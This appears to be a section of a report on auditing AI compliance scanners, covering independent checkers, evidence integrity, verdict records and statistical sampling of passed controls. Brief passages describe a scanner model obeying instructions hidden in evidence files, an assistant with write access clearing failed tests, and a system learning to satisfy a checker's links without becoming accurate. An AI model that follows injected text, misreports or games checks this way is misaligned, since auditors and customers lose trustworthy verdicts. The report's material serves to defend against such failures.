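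If the seller chooses which passes to re-test, it can choose good ones. DeepDelver pointed out the unusual Duos Edge report so that Delve couldn't pick it to show how customised its reports were. The checker should draw the sample from the full list of passes, and the people responsible for the scanner or the controls shouldn't know in advance which ones it will draw.

DeepDelver gives an example in which changing the auditor wasn't enough. Prescient Assurance, which DeepDelver considers a serious firm, wrote its own tests for the software company Lovable. But DeepDelver says that Delve supplied the description of Lovable's systems, the list of controls and the same template board minutes that other customers had received. DeepDelver assumes that Prescient was misled. If so, a well-intentioned auditor still passed controls on false evidence because the evidence came through the provider.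 A checker needs to get the source records without going through the scanner or its seller.

The contract should state before the work starts who will receive the checker's results, and neither the seller nor the manager responsible for the controls should be able to block them. Otherwise, a checker who finds 40 false passes might be allowed to tell only the seller, and the customers relying on those passes would not find out. The checker can leave out confidential details and still report the number of false passes.

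A bad answer to one of the four questions can undo good answers to the others. For example, a well-paid outside expert who is completely free to publish is still a poor check if the seller picks the cases. If all four answers are good, the checker can examine an independent sample, meaning verdicts drawn at random and re-tested by someone who has no stake in the result and does not depend on the scanner.

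The usual candidates differ a good deal:

| Checker | Payment | Choice of sample | Evidence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's own quality team | Seller | Seller | Seller's platform | Seller decides |
| Auditor in the seller's package | Seller sets the fee | Auditor, within the seller's deadline | Often the seller's platform | Auditor, unless the contract restricts it |
| Company's internal audit team | Company | Internal audit | Company's systems, if the team has its own access | Audit committee, but perhaps not customers |
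| Outside reviewer hired by the audit committee | Company, through the committee | Reviewer | Company's systems, if the contract provides access | As agreed before the work |

Delve's free re-audits do only moderately well on these questions. Delve promised to connect customers with an independent, peer-reviewed auditor, so a different firm would look at the controls. But Delve would make the introduction and presumably pay for the audit. The offer doesn't specify whether the auditor would collect evidence directly from the customer's systems, or who would see a bad result. It also includes engagement letters from auditors, which customers can show to their own clients. Such a letter proves only that someone has agreed to do an audit, so it isn't evidence that anyone has tested the controls.

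A customer could improve the arrangement by choosing an auditor who gets no other work from Delve and giving that auditor direct access to the login, personnel and ticketing systems.

In the invented company with 1,200 controls, neither the compliance manager whose staff uploaded the 120 screenshots nor the scanner's seller should check them. The internal audit team could do it cheaply if it reports to the audit committee, draws its own sample and has its own login to the source systems. If it can access only the compliance dashboard, it will check the same 120 images the scanner checked.

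## Securing the evidence and recording each verdict

A checker with their own login to the source systems may still be unable to judge a verdict from months ago. Since then, IT may have closed the contractor's account, and the tool provider may have replaced the model that read the evidence. The company therefore has to save what the scanner read and how it reached the verdict at the time of each scan.

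### Ranking evidence by its route to the assessor

The PCAOB's preference for direct evidence over indirect, and for originals over copies, gives an order for the five usual ways in which a record reaches an assessor. From strongest to weakest, they are:

| Route | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor reads the source system | What the system held at that moment and, from its change history, earlier | Unconnected systems, settings staged for the query, entries that were false from the start |
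| The audited party exports it while the assessor watches | That the file came from this system with these filters | Anything people prepared beforehand |
| The audited party exports it alone | What the system held, if the row count and the query check out | Missing rows and later edits |
| Screenshot | What one screen displayed | Other screens, the rest of the period, edits to the image |
| Written assertion | That someone made the statement | Whether it is true |

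An observed export ranks below a direct reading partly because, as the PCAOB notes, any observation covers only the moment when someone is watching, and people may work differently when watched.

FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, also gives screenshots little weight. Its *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires assessors to examine the security measures themselves and not "simply review documentation or screenshots". An earlier, stricter draft from May (FedRAMP, 2026) barred assessors from relying on "screenshots, configuration dumps, or other static output", except to judge the process that produces them.

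FedRAMP also asks for two kinds of proof. A cloud company shows that its firewall rules are in place and that they block traffic. In the access review, an account list that marks the contractor as disabled is the first kind of proof, and a log entry for a refused login is the second.

The order applies only to evidence about the same fact. A genuine April screenshot of the right system is better evidence about April than a direct query in July that returns only the current setting.

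In the example of 1,200 controls, 120 passes rest on uploaded screenshots, and 40 of those are false. If the scanner could read the source systems instead, and these passes were false only as often as the others (one in seventy), about 2 would be false. That estimate is optimistic, since people often upload screenshots because the tool has no connection to the system, but it shows that better evidence would help most with the screenshot passes.

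### Counting before testing

Someone should confirm that a list is complete before anyone tests it. *IPE Fundamentals for SOC Examinations* (2026), a presentation by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, recommends reconciling the number of records with an expected total. ("IPE" is "information produced by the entity", where the entity is the audited company.) If the list is incomplete, an auditor can't conclude that the control covered the whole risk, however careful the review was.

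A scanner that starts by counting rows will catch the filtered export that lacks the contractor's row. If the sheet has 639 rows and the login system held 640 accounts on the day of the review, the scanner will stop and request the sheet again.

The expected total has to come from a source the exporter doesn't control, such as the login system's own count or an invoice from a supplier that charges by account. Equal totals aren't enough, because a duplicated row can offset a missing one. It's safer to compare the account names and look for any that appear on only one of the two lists.

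Forvis Mazars also recommends checking the date range and account types. Privileged accounts and the service accounts that programs use to log in are easy to filter out. The firm warns that auditors can't rely on a report if nobody can explain how the system generates it, so the company should save the query with the result.

The same test applies to the list of systems. FedRAMP advises assessors to look beyond the dashboard, because a green status can hide missing accounts, an incomplete inventory or a faulty integration. The finance department's records of payments to software suppliers are a useful second source, since they may show payments for a system that nobody connected to the scanner.

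An empty result needs to be checked. If a query for overdue removals returns nothing, the scanner can next request a ticket that is known to exist. If that request also returns nothing, the connection has failed, and the first result is not evidence that no removals are overdue.

### Hashes, timestamps and append-only logs

Once the evidence is complete, the company needs a way to prove later that nobody has changed it. The usual tool is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 letters and digits. Changing even one character in the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

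The US Department of Defense (DoD) uses hashes in CMMC, its programme for assessing contractors' cybersecurity. The procedure in the DoD's *CMMC Hashing Guide* (2025) lets an assessor leave confidential files with the contractor and still detect changes to them. A script hashes each file, lists the hashes and then hashes the list. The assessor enters the list's hash in a government database, and the contractor must keep the files for six years. If anyone edits a file, its hash changes, which changes the list, so the list's hash no longer matches the one in the database.

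Moving a file without tampering with it can also break the match. The DoD warns that systems such as SharePoint may alter a file's metadata during upload, and recommends storing the files in a zip archive.

A hash can't prove that a file is valid evidence. The guide's own example lists a policy document, a network diagram and a security plan, all with the same hash. That hash, which begins E3B0C442, is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. The three files were presumably placeholders for the demonstration, but the procedure still worked on them, and it would work equally well on a forged removal ticket.

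In the DoD's procedure, the contractor runs the hashing script after the assessors have gathered all the evidence, so an edit made before then causes no hash mismatch. A scanner can close most of this gap by hashing each file as soon as it receives it.

A company could still replace both a file and its hash. A trusted timestamp makes that harder. An outside service receives the hash, adds the time and signs the two together. The signature proves that the file existed by that time, but not when someone wrote it. A review sheet dated June whose first timestamp is from September may be genuine, but the company has no proof that it existed before September.

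An append-only log, which lets people add entries but not remove them, also protects the order of events. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes an internet standard for such logs. Someone signs a statement, and a separate service checks it against a registration policy, adds it to the log and issues a receipt. Birkholz and colleagues compare this process to notarisation. They wrote the standard for software supply chains, but a company could register scanner verdicts in the same way. A manager who later wanted to change a fail to a pass would have to add a second verdict, and the first would stay in the log.

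All three tools show that a file or statement has not changed since someone captured it, but not that it was true. Birkholz and colleagues note that a signature may still verify after people have found the signed information unreliable. A log also can't reveal a statement that nobody registered, so it helps to number the verdicts in advance and look for gaps.

### Separating extraction from decision

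A model that reads a folder and returns "pass" makes dozens of small judgements that nobody can inspect. The alternative is to have the model only extract facts, each with its date and its place in the file, and let fixed rules compare them with the requirement. For the access review, the facts would include the review date, the decision on each account and the date of each removal. The rules then give one of three results:

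- Fail, if the facts contradict any condition.
- Not shown, if no condition fails but at least one necessary fact is missing.
- Pass, if the facts satisfy every condition.

The covering memo now has much less influence. "IT removed every account" doesn't give a removal date for the third account, so the date stays missing and the result can't be a pass. The model could still misread a table, or follow an instruction in the file and report a removal that never happened. A simple program can catch some of these errors by searching the file for the exact words the model cites. Liu and Gao's experiment used a more flexible version of this check, in which a separate call compared claims with code.

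Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) tested a system like this in *Code-as-Auditor*. GPT-5 translated each article of a law into program code with two main conditions, one for whether the article applies and one for whether the organisation complied. A checking step scored each version of the code, and GPT-5 revised it over up to ten rounds. For each case, the system then split the conditions into small questions about who acted, what they did, when and where. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered each question with true, false or none, and the code worked out the verdict from the answers.

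In one Korean case, an agency outsourced the processing of 170 million facial images in June 2020 but did not disclose this on its website until October 2021. A model judging the case as a whole classified the agency as compliant because of the disclosure. A separate question about timing exposed the violation, since people must be able to look up such arrangements at any time.

The overall results give more reason to worry about false passes, which correspond to missed violations in the table. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls with both missed violations and false alarms.

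| Law | Missed, asking the model directly | Missed, Code-as-Auditor | F1, asking directly | F1, Code-as-Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 4.0% | 15.5% | 46.0 | 90.7 |
| GDPR | 27.2% | 25.3% | 43.5 | 61.2 |
| Korean privacy law | 12.5% | 20.0% | 29.4 | 55.3 |

Code-as-Auditor had much higher F1 scores than asking the model directly, but it missed more violations under two of the three laws. Its advantage came mostly from avoiding false alarms. The published scores imply that about 70% of the AI Act violations reported by direct questioning were false, compared with about 2% for Code-as-Auditor. A buyer who sees only the F1 score would not learn that the miss rate had almost quadrupled.

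The treatment of missing facts may be part of the reason. Kim and colleagues resolve unproven conditions "against violation", on the legal principle that what is not in the record does not exist. That suits a regulator who has to prove a breach. A compliance scanner needs the opposite rule, because the company is claiming that its control worked. Their system also can't tell whether a fact is absent from the record or the model failed to find it. But each "none" belongs to a specific question, so a reviewer gets a list of what to look for.

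The Korean test cases came from 406 decisions by the country's privacy regulator, which GPT-5 had condensed into short descriptions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may have removed distractions and buried facts found in the original records, so a scanner working through a real evidence folder may do worse. But the rules greatly helped a weak model. On a set of questions about US telemarketing rules, Qwen2.5-7B alone was right 44.6% of the time, compared with 92.0% for Code-as-Auditor and 90.7% for GPT-5 alone.

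### Requirements that rules can't settle

Even a perfect reader needs a rule with the same meaning as the requirement. Kim and colleagues say their checking step makes the code well formed but does not certify that it preserves the law's meaning. They also leave out reasoning by analogy with earlier cases, which lawyers and auditors routinely use.

The access review has this problem because the control requires the company to track changes "to completion" but sets no deadline, so a rule can't decide when an unfinished removal becomes a failure. If the company's written procedure allows 14 days, a rule can check whether a removal met that deadline, but somebody still has to judge whether 14 days is reasonable for a departed contractor with access to customer data. A rule also can't easily decide whether an employee needs a particular privilege, or whether a manager who approved 640 accounts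 in four minutes reviewed them.

A person should make these decisions, and the record should identify them as that person's judgement. Bhaladhare's master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (2026), describes an arrangement in which fixed rules choose the relevant controls, a model scores the evidence from 0 to 5, and a person confirms or overrides every score. A claim with no supporting file gets a 1. The final report includes the number of overrides.

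In a test of 90 control assessments with invented evidence, two people agreed with each other on 72.2% of the assessments, and the model matched their consensus on 81.1%. A human decision therefore isn't a fixed standard, so a reviewer should record a reason as well as a score. A low number of overrides could mean that the model is good or that the reviewer is approving its verdicts without checking them.

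### Conclusions as checkable claims

A conclusion such as "the access review operated effectively" is too broad to check in one step. In *From Output Quality to Auditability*, Qian and Ge (2026) propose splitting a model's conclusions into small claims, linking each claim to its evidence, and recording which claims depend on others.

Their invented example is a report that a new method scored 58.1 on a mathematics test, against 52.3 for the old one. Both numbers are correct, but they come from different versions of the test. Rerunning the new method for 40 minutes will produce 58.1 again and won't reveal the problem, whereas a reviewer with the claims laid out can compare the two test versions in about three seconds.

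An access review can fail in the same way. A second-quarter review that uses a genuine account list from the first quarter is incomplete, even if the sheet covers every account on that list. The conclusion therefore depends on at least four claims: the list is complete for the review date, every account on it has a decision, the reviewer marked three accounts for removal, and IT removed all three on time. The last claim depends on the third. A checker with little time can start with the quickest comparison that could overturn the conclusion, which here is between the three accounts marked for removal and the two tickets.

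Qian and Ge set out a research agenda and have not tested a finished system. They warn that such a structure doesn't guarantee truth, since a claim can lose its context and a link can lead to the wrong evidence. The system under review also produces the structure, so it may learn to produce links that satisfy a checker without becoming more accurate. Someone who didn't build the scanner should follow a few links to the source.

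### The verdict record

The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the documentation standard for public-company audits, also requires records that let an experienced outsider follow the work and see who did it and when. Auditors must identify the items they inspected and keep information that contradicts their conclusion. An oral explanation can clarify the written record but can't replace missing evidence of the work.

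For an AI verdict, this means keeping the evidence files and their hashes, the passages relied on, the requirement, the model and its version, the prompt, the output, any human changes and the times. Here is a complete record for the access review, with invented details and shortened hashes:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control and period | Quarterly access review of the login system, 1 April to 30 June 2026 |
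| Requirement text | "The company reviews user access quarterly and tracks required changes to completion." Procedure, version 3: removals within 14 days |
| File A | Accounts existing on 16 June. Scanner read the login system directly. 640 accounts. Hash 9f3a61c2… |
| File B | Review sheet. Control's owner exported it. 640 rows, and all names match file A. Hash 41d7be08… |
| File C | Removal tickets since 16 June. Scanner read the ticketing system directly. Query for a known ticket succeeded. Hash c85502ee… |
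| File D | Status and change history of the three accounts. Scanner read the login system directly. Hash 07ba93f4… |
| Passages relied on | B, cell B2: review on 16 June. B, rows 88, 214 and 397: "remove". C: tickets 4471 and 4472, completed 18 June. D: first two accounts disabled 18 June, third still active |
| Model and version | Reader-2, version of 18 June 2026, with its settings |
| Prompt | Saved in full, including all the file text the model received. Hash e619d0a7… |
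| Output | The extracted facts, exactly as the model returned them |
| Rules and results | Review within the quarter: true. Decision for every account: true. Every removal within 14 days: false for row 397 |
| Verdict | Fail |
| Human changes | 13 July: internal auditor confirmed the fail. 15 July: IT disabled the third account; verdict unchanged |
| Time | Files read 10 July, 09:02 to 09:05 UTC. Verdict 09:06. Outside timestamp 09:07 |

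The full prompt matters because it may contain text that someone wrote to steer the model, and the output needs to be saved because the same model may answer differently next time. If the scanner had lost its connection to the login system and couldn't read file D, and the third account had no ticket, the last rule would have returned "not shown".

A "not shown" result should also appear in the published report. FedRAMP wants assessors' summaries to include where a measure failed, lacked support or remained in dispute, so that a reader can tell a broken control from one without enough evidence.

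These records contain staff names and details of security weaknesses. Hashing them doesn't hide this information, so the company has to restrict access to the files or encrypt them.

### Who may change a test status

A careful record is of little use if somebody can change "fail" to "pass" on the dashboard, and an AI assistant may now be able to do so. Tarre (2026), in *Secureframe launches hosted AI server for compliance*, reports that the compliance company Secureframe lets customers connect assistants such as Claude to their live compliance data. Users can ask an assistant in ordinary language to find failing controls, create plans to fix them and update test statuses.

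Looking up failing controls this way is convenient and carries little risk to the verdicts. Write access is riskier because the assistant could wrongly change a control's status even if the scanner made no mistake. It may follow instructions hidden in a supplier's document. It might also clear every failed test when an engineer who has fixed only a few asks it to "clear the failed tests".

An assistant that can read statuses and propose changes, but not make them, can still do most of the useful work. Each change should be approved by someone who isn't responsible for the control and who sees the evidence as well as the assistant's summary of it. The log should name both the assistant and the person who made the request, because "changed by AI" doesn't identify anyone who can answer for the change.

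The company's staff need limits too. FedRAMP allows a cloud company and its assessor to work in the same platform, but their records must remain distinct, and the company should not edit the substance of the assessor's findings. The company may change the formatting, but the assessor must then check that the published version keeps the original meaning.

It also helps to store the scanner's verdict, the human decision and the repair status in separate fields. IT's repair on 15 July then closes the repair task without changing the second-quarter fail to a pass. Under PCAOB rules, auditors can't delete documents once their file is complete, and anything they add needs a date, a name and a reason. A company can apply the same rule to its dashboard and regularly send internal audit a list of every status that changed from fail to pass.

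## Drawing a sample of passed controls

Once a company has saved its evidence and protected its verdicts from later changes, a checker can re-test the verdicts. At two hours each, re-testing all 1,080 passes in the example would take 2,160 hours, more than a year's work for one person. A random sample can support a conclusion about all of them in much less time, but the checker has to make several decisions before looking at any evidence.

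### Listing the passes

The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the UK version of the international standard on audit sampling, defines a population as all the data from which an auditor selects a sample and about which the auditor wants to draw conclusions. For a check on the scanner, the population is every control the scanner passed in the period.

Each item in this population is a verdict on a whole control, whereas auditors usually sample items within one control, such as accounts or departed employees. Re-testing a selected control can require a second sample. If the nightly backup is selected, for example, whoever re-tests it still has to choose which nights to examine.

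Re-examining all 120 fails would give the company no proof that any of the 1,080 passes was sound. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) study software that selects some items for review and sets the rest aside, and they include compliance audits among its uses. They prove that checking only the selected items can't put a useful upper limit on what the software missed, because the results would be the same whether the items set aside contained no misses or were all misses.

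The list must also be complete. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's US standard on audit sampling, gives the example of an auditor who looks for unrecorded purchases by sampling the recorded ones, which can't work. Similarly, a control that the scanner skipped won't appear among its passes, so the checker should compare the list with the company's full register of controls. If the scanner tests some controls monthly, the checker must decide whether to count each of them once or twelve times a year. This report's example counts each control once.

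### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers already use a test of this kind. In a US lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection of millions. Software picks out the likely ones, and often nobody reads the rest, known as the null set or discard pile. In an elusion test, people read a random sample of that pile. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define the quantity that the test estimates:

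Elusion = FN / (FN + TN)

FN is the number of relevant documents in the discard pile, and TN is the number of irrelevant ones. For a scanner, failed controls correspond to relevant documents, and the passes make up the discard pile. Elusion is the share of passes that are false, which is 5% in the example.

A patent dispute over a neck-worn fan, O2COOL v. Deal Genius, shows the test in use. According to the decision on FindLaw, Deal Genius read a sample of 2,397 documents from its null set of 590,706 and found two more that it should have handed over. That is less than 0.1% of the sample, but it projects to about 490 documents in the full null set. Ten days earlier, Deal Genius had handed over 54 documents. An estimate based on two documents is very rough, but a large share of the documents the other side is looking for can clearly remain in the null set even when the elusion rate is tiny.

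The result also depends on which documents count as discarded. In the same dispute, according to the law firm Sidley, the court's special master included documents that people had read and rejected, which many tests leave out. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives a hypothetical example. Reviewers read one million of five million documents and accept 250,000 as relevant. A sample of only the four million unread documents suggests that they found 76% of the relevant ones. Sampling the accepted and rejected documents as well lowers the figure to 37%, mainly because reviewers had wrongly rejected about 300,000.

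A June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, quoted by ACEDS, supports this with a real comparison. An elusion sample suggested that a review had found 100% of the relevant documents. When an expert examined a random sample of the full collection without knowing the earlier decisions, the figure was 64%. Courts in the Uber and Insulin Pricing lawsuits refused to accept an elusion sample alone. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article, has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in both lawsuits, so he isn't neutral, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on his position.

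Passes that a manager has already approved should stay in the population, since the manager may have looked at the same false screenshot as the scanner. A checker who also wants the miss rate needs a second sample, drawn from the controls the scanner failed, because the miss rate depends on how many controls truly failed. Mixing the two samples also means that the people re-testing can't assume the scanner passed every control they see.

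### Fixing the verdicts and drawing at random

The checker should save the list of verdicts, with a hash and an outside timestamp, before drawing the sample. If the tool provider could rerun the scanner on the selected controls, it could replace false passes with correct fails, and the sample would then understate the error rate of the original report.

After that, the checker numbers the passes from 1 to 1,080 and uses a random number generator to draw the sample. The generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. A good seed is a number that nobody could have known when the list was fixed, such as the next evening's lottery result. The company then can't prepare the selected controls in advance, the checker can't quietly draw again until a convenient sample turns up, and anyone can repeat the draw later.

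Other methods are riskier. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish audit regulator's version of the same international standard, permits systematic selection, in which the auditor picks a random starting point and then takes, say, every 50th item. But the list must not have a pattern that matches the interval. If the list repeats 18 controls in the same order for each of 60 systems, taking every 18th entry selects the same control 60 times. Taking a block of neighbouring items, such as all the passes from July, rarely supports a conclusion about the whole list because neighbouring items tend to be alike.

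The standards differ on haphazard selection, where a person picks items without a system while trying to avoid bias. The PCAOB accepts it as one way to get a representative sample, while IAASA considers it unsuitable for statistical sampling. IAASA's rule is better here because the calculations below require a known chance of selection for each pass, and that chance is unknown when a person picks haphazardly.

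A disappointing sample also can't be discarded and replaced. Lawyers have sometimes resumed their review after a bad elusion test and tested again, repeating this until a sample contained no relevant documents. Lewis and colleagues show that this biases the result, because the process tends to stop on a lucky draw. If 5% of passes are false, a random sample of 59 will contain no false pass slightly less than 5% of the time. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one such sample is 39%. A provider that really has improved its scanner can have it tested again, but Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require a fresh sample, because the old one has already influenced the changes.

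### Easy cases and confident errors

A busy checker may prefer passes that are easy to re-test. In the example, these are the 960 passes based on data read directly from the company's systems, because the connections already exist. Sampling only from this group would give an estimated false-pass share of about 1.5% instead of 5%.

Many scanners attach a confidence score to each verdict, and a company might check the passes with the lowest scores. This can help find blurred images and ambiguous dates, but it is unlikely to catch a well-forged ticket or a neatly filtered export, because such files are easy for the model to process and contain nothing that would lower the score.

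Researchers have known for years that sampling only a model's low-confidence predictions misses its confident errors. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) gives the example of an image classifier that labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) reports errors that a video-analysis model made at the 94th percentile of its confidence.

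The score can still help organise a sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) recommends dividing outputs into groups by confidence and sampling from every group, including the most confident. The final estimate has to account for each group's size.

Asking a second AI model to check the passes is cheaper than asking a person, but the second model may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined how language models had judged 84 cases that one judging model had confidently got wrong. Of their 252 verdicts, 218 repeated the error, compared with an expected 121. Some of these "errors" may be matters of opinion, since several people had labelled the cases behind 72 errors in the study and had all agreed on only 10. Even so, agreement between two models is weak evidence that a pass is sound.

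A second model is useful if people still re-test a random sample. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes this as two-stage sampling, with cheap AI ratings for every item and expensive human ratings for some. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests how well such a method works when the AI judges are bad. In one simulation, all the judges were wrong on the same 8% of cases. The statistical guarantees still held because they came from the random human checks. The quality of the judges affected only how many human checks the method needed.

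### How many passes to re-test

The checker first sets the highest acceptable share of false passes, which auditors call the tolerable rate. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less when the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when other tests support the same conclusion. These figures are for deviations within one control in a financial audit. No standard sets a tolerable rate for a scanner's passes, so the company and the users of its report have to choose one.

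Suppose that a share p of the passes is false. A pass drawn at random is then sound with probability 1 − p, and n passes are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The checker wants n to be large enough that a scanner with this false-pass share would produce a clean sample, one with no false passes, at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the sample size. The inequality turns round because ln(1 − p) is negative:

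n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| False-pass share to rule out | Exact result | Passes to re-test | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4 | 29 | 30 |
| 5% | 58.4 | 59 | 60 |
| 1% | 298.1 | 299 | 300 |

The last column uses the approximation n ≈ 3 / p, which works for small p because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Conversely, a sample of n passes with no false passes rules out, at 95% confidence, a false-pass share above about 3 / n. The PCAOB reaches almost the same number in an example where no deviations in 60 items leave an acceptably low risk that the true rate exceeds 5%.

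Medical researchers use this formula for small trials in which nobody suffers a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the example of a drug added to a chemotherapy that can damage hearing. If none of seven patients loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the rate is below 31%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from this that the drug is harmless.

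The formula treats the list of passes as endless. With only 1,080 passes, each sound one the checker removes makes the next draw slightly more likely to be false, so 57 re-tests would be enough for 5%, and 257 instead of 299 for 1%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the exact method for a finite list. Most checkers can ignore the difference and treat the extra re-tests as a small safety margin.

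Lawyers also have a customary sample size, 2,399 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that a sample this large estimates elusion to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, and calls the profession's attachment to it "an odd fixation". The calculation allows for elusion as high as 50%. A sample of 2,399 would be wrong for the example, which has fewer than half that many passes.

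### What no errors in 59 means

A clean sample of 59 passed controls supports the statement, with 95% confidence, that the false-pass share is below 5%. The 95% means that if the share were 5% or more, a sample of 59 would be clean at most one time in twenty over repeated sampling. It doesn't mean that any particular pass has a 95% chance of being right.

The scanner may still have made mistakes even if the sample is clean. If 2% of the passes were false, which would be about 22 controls in the example, a sample of 59 would include none of them 30% of the time. The result also applies to the list as a whole, not to each part of it. A sample of 59 would include only six or seven of the passes that rest on screenshots, too few to support firm conclusions about that group. The result covers only the verdicts on the fixed list, so it gives no assurance about passes from a new version of the model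 next quarter.

The calculation assumes that whoever does the re-test recognises every false pass in the sample. If they would catch only 80%, a clean sample of 59 rules out a false-pass share above 6.25% (5% divided by 0.8). If they reread the same forged screenshots, a clean sample may rule out very little.

Allowing no errors is also a hard test for a good scanner. If 1% of a scanner's passes are false, it would still fail 45% of the time, because that is the chance that a random sample of 59 passes includes at least one false one. A company that expects a few errors can plan for a sample of 93, which can contain one false pass and still support the claim that the share is below 5%. The checker has to choose between 59 and 93 before the draw, since extending a sample of 59 after finding an error also gives the scanner a second chance to pass.

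### Taking more of the risky passes

A simple random sample of 90 from the example's 1,080 passes would contain about 10 of the 120 that rely on uploaded screenshots, and usually between 5 and 15. The checker knows before the draw which passes rely on screenshots, so they can choose how many of those to include instead of leaving the number to chance.

Stratification means dividing a population into groups, called strata, and sampling each one separately. Here the checker draws 30 passes at random from the 120 and 60 from the other 960, for the same total of 90. The last two columns of the table show the highest share of passes in each group that could be false, at 95% confidence, if the checker finds no false passes in that group's sample. The formula is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of passes sampled from the group.

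| Evidence | Passes | False passes | Simple sample (average) | Stratified sample | Left open, simple | Left open, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded screenshots | 120 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 26% | 9.5% |
| Data read directly | 960 | 14 | 80 | 60 | 3.7% | 4.9% |

The stratified sample gives a much more precise estimate for the screenshots and only a slightly less precise one for the rest. It will also include about 11 false passes, compared with four or five in a simple sample, and each has a cause the company can investigate.

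The estimate for the whole company also improves. Its typical error falls from about 2.2 percentage points to 1.6, and a simple random sample would need about 160 passes to match that. The improvement depends on guessing correctly which group is worse. If the screenshots had turned out no worse than the rest, the typical error would have risen to about 2.5 points, so a wrong guess does fairly little harm.

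Eleven of the 90 sampled passes were false, or 12%, but the rate among all passes may differ because a third of the sample comes from a group that makes up only a ninth of the passes. The checker therefore has to project each stratum separately and then combine the projections, as both the FRC and IAASA tell auditors to do.

Evidence type is usually the best basis for strata because it affects which kinds of false pass are possible and is already in the verdict record. The model version is another good choice if the provider changed it during the period, because a new version may misread something that the old one read correctly. Without separate strata, the sample could include only two or three passes from a faulty version that was in use for a short time.

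Strata by control owner are harder to justify. Someone who backdates one review may well have backdated others, so errors could be concentrated in one person's controls. But a company with 40 owners would average 27 passes per owner, too few to sample separately at a reasonable cost, and staff may take being sampled individually as an accusation. Grouping owners by department is a workable compromise.

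The harm a control's failure would cause may not predict whether its pass is false. A pass on the control that limits who can send payments is no more likely to be false than a pass on visitor badges, but a false one would do more harm. The PCAOB tells financial auditors to examine individually any item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, and to sample the rest. A company could re-test its 20 most important controls in full and draw a sample from the remaining passes.

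Using all of these characteristics at once would make the strata too small to be useful. Three types of evidence, ten departments, two model versions and three levels of consequence make 180 strata, with an average of six passes in each. One or two characteristics are normally enough.

### Several passes from the same client

An audit firm may want to know how reliable a scanner is across all the firm's clients. Getting access to a client's systems takes time, so the firm might choose some clients at random and re-test ten passes at each. Passes at one client tend to be right or wrong together because they depend on the same staff, connections and date formats. The tenth re-test at a client therefore adds less information than the first re-test at a new one.

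Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to safety tests of AI models, where many test prompts come from the same few templates:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of passes sampled from each client and ρ (rho) is the correlation between errors at the same client. If ρ is 0, finding one false pass doesn't help the checker predict whether the client's other passes are false. If ρ is 1, a client's passes are either all right or all wrong. With ten passes per client and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The sample therefore has to grow from 59 passes to 59 × 3.7, or about 219, from 22 clients.

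An audit firm that ignored this and re-tested 59 passes from six clients would learn only about as much as it would from 16 independent passes. If it found no false passes, their true share could still be as high as about 17%, although the firm might report at most 5%.

Taking fewer passes from each client reduces the problem. With two per client, the design effect is 1.3, and 77 passes from 39 clients are enough. Whether that is cheaper depends on the cost of gaining access to another client relative to the cost of another re-test. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and a firm would need a pilot study to estimate its own. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cautions that using the design effect this way is only a first approximation.

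The company in the example can avoid the adjustment if its checker draws individual passes from the full list of 1,080. The formula then holds for that list even if every error comes from one office. It would not hold if the checker picked a few offices to save travel and tested several passes at each.

### Cost and when to check every pass

At two hours per re-test, 59 passes take 118 hours and 299 take 598. Once the list of passes is long, its length makes little difference, as IAASA points out, so a company with 10,000 passes also needs to re-test about 59. The tolerable rate matters much more, because halving it doubles the sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the number of checks must grow in the same proportion under any procedure, even an audit that adapts as it goes and may examine every item the software selected.

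Judges have had to decide whether such costs are reasonable, as in City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt, where the plaintiffs wanted to sample the documents that search terms had missed. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the court found a random sample reasonable and proportionate, partly because so much was at stake for the company. By the same reasoning, a small supplier with little customer data could defend a tolerable rate of 10% and 29 re-tests, but a payroll processor would find that harder.

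Sampling saves little work on a short list. If a company has only 80 passed controls, it has to re-test 42 of them to rule out four or more false passes, so it may as well re-test them all. A full check also makes sense when re-testing takes little effort, for instance when a fixed rule can compare two reliable source records for every control.

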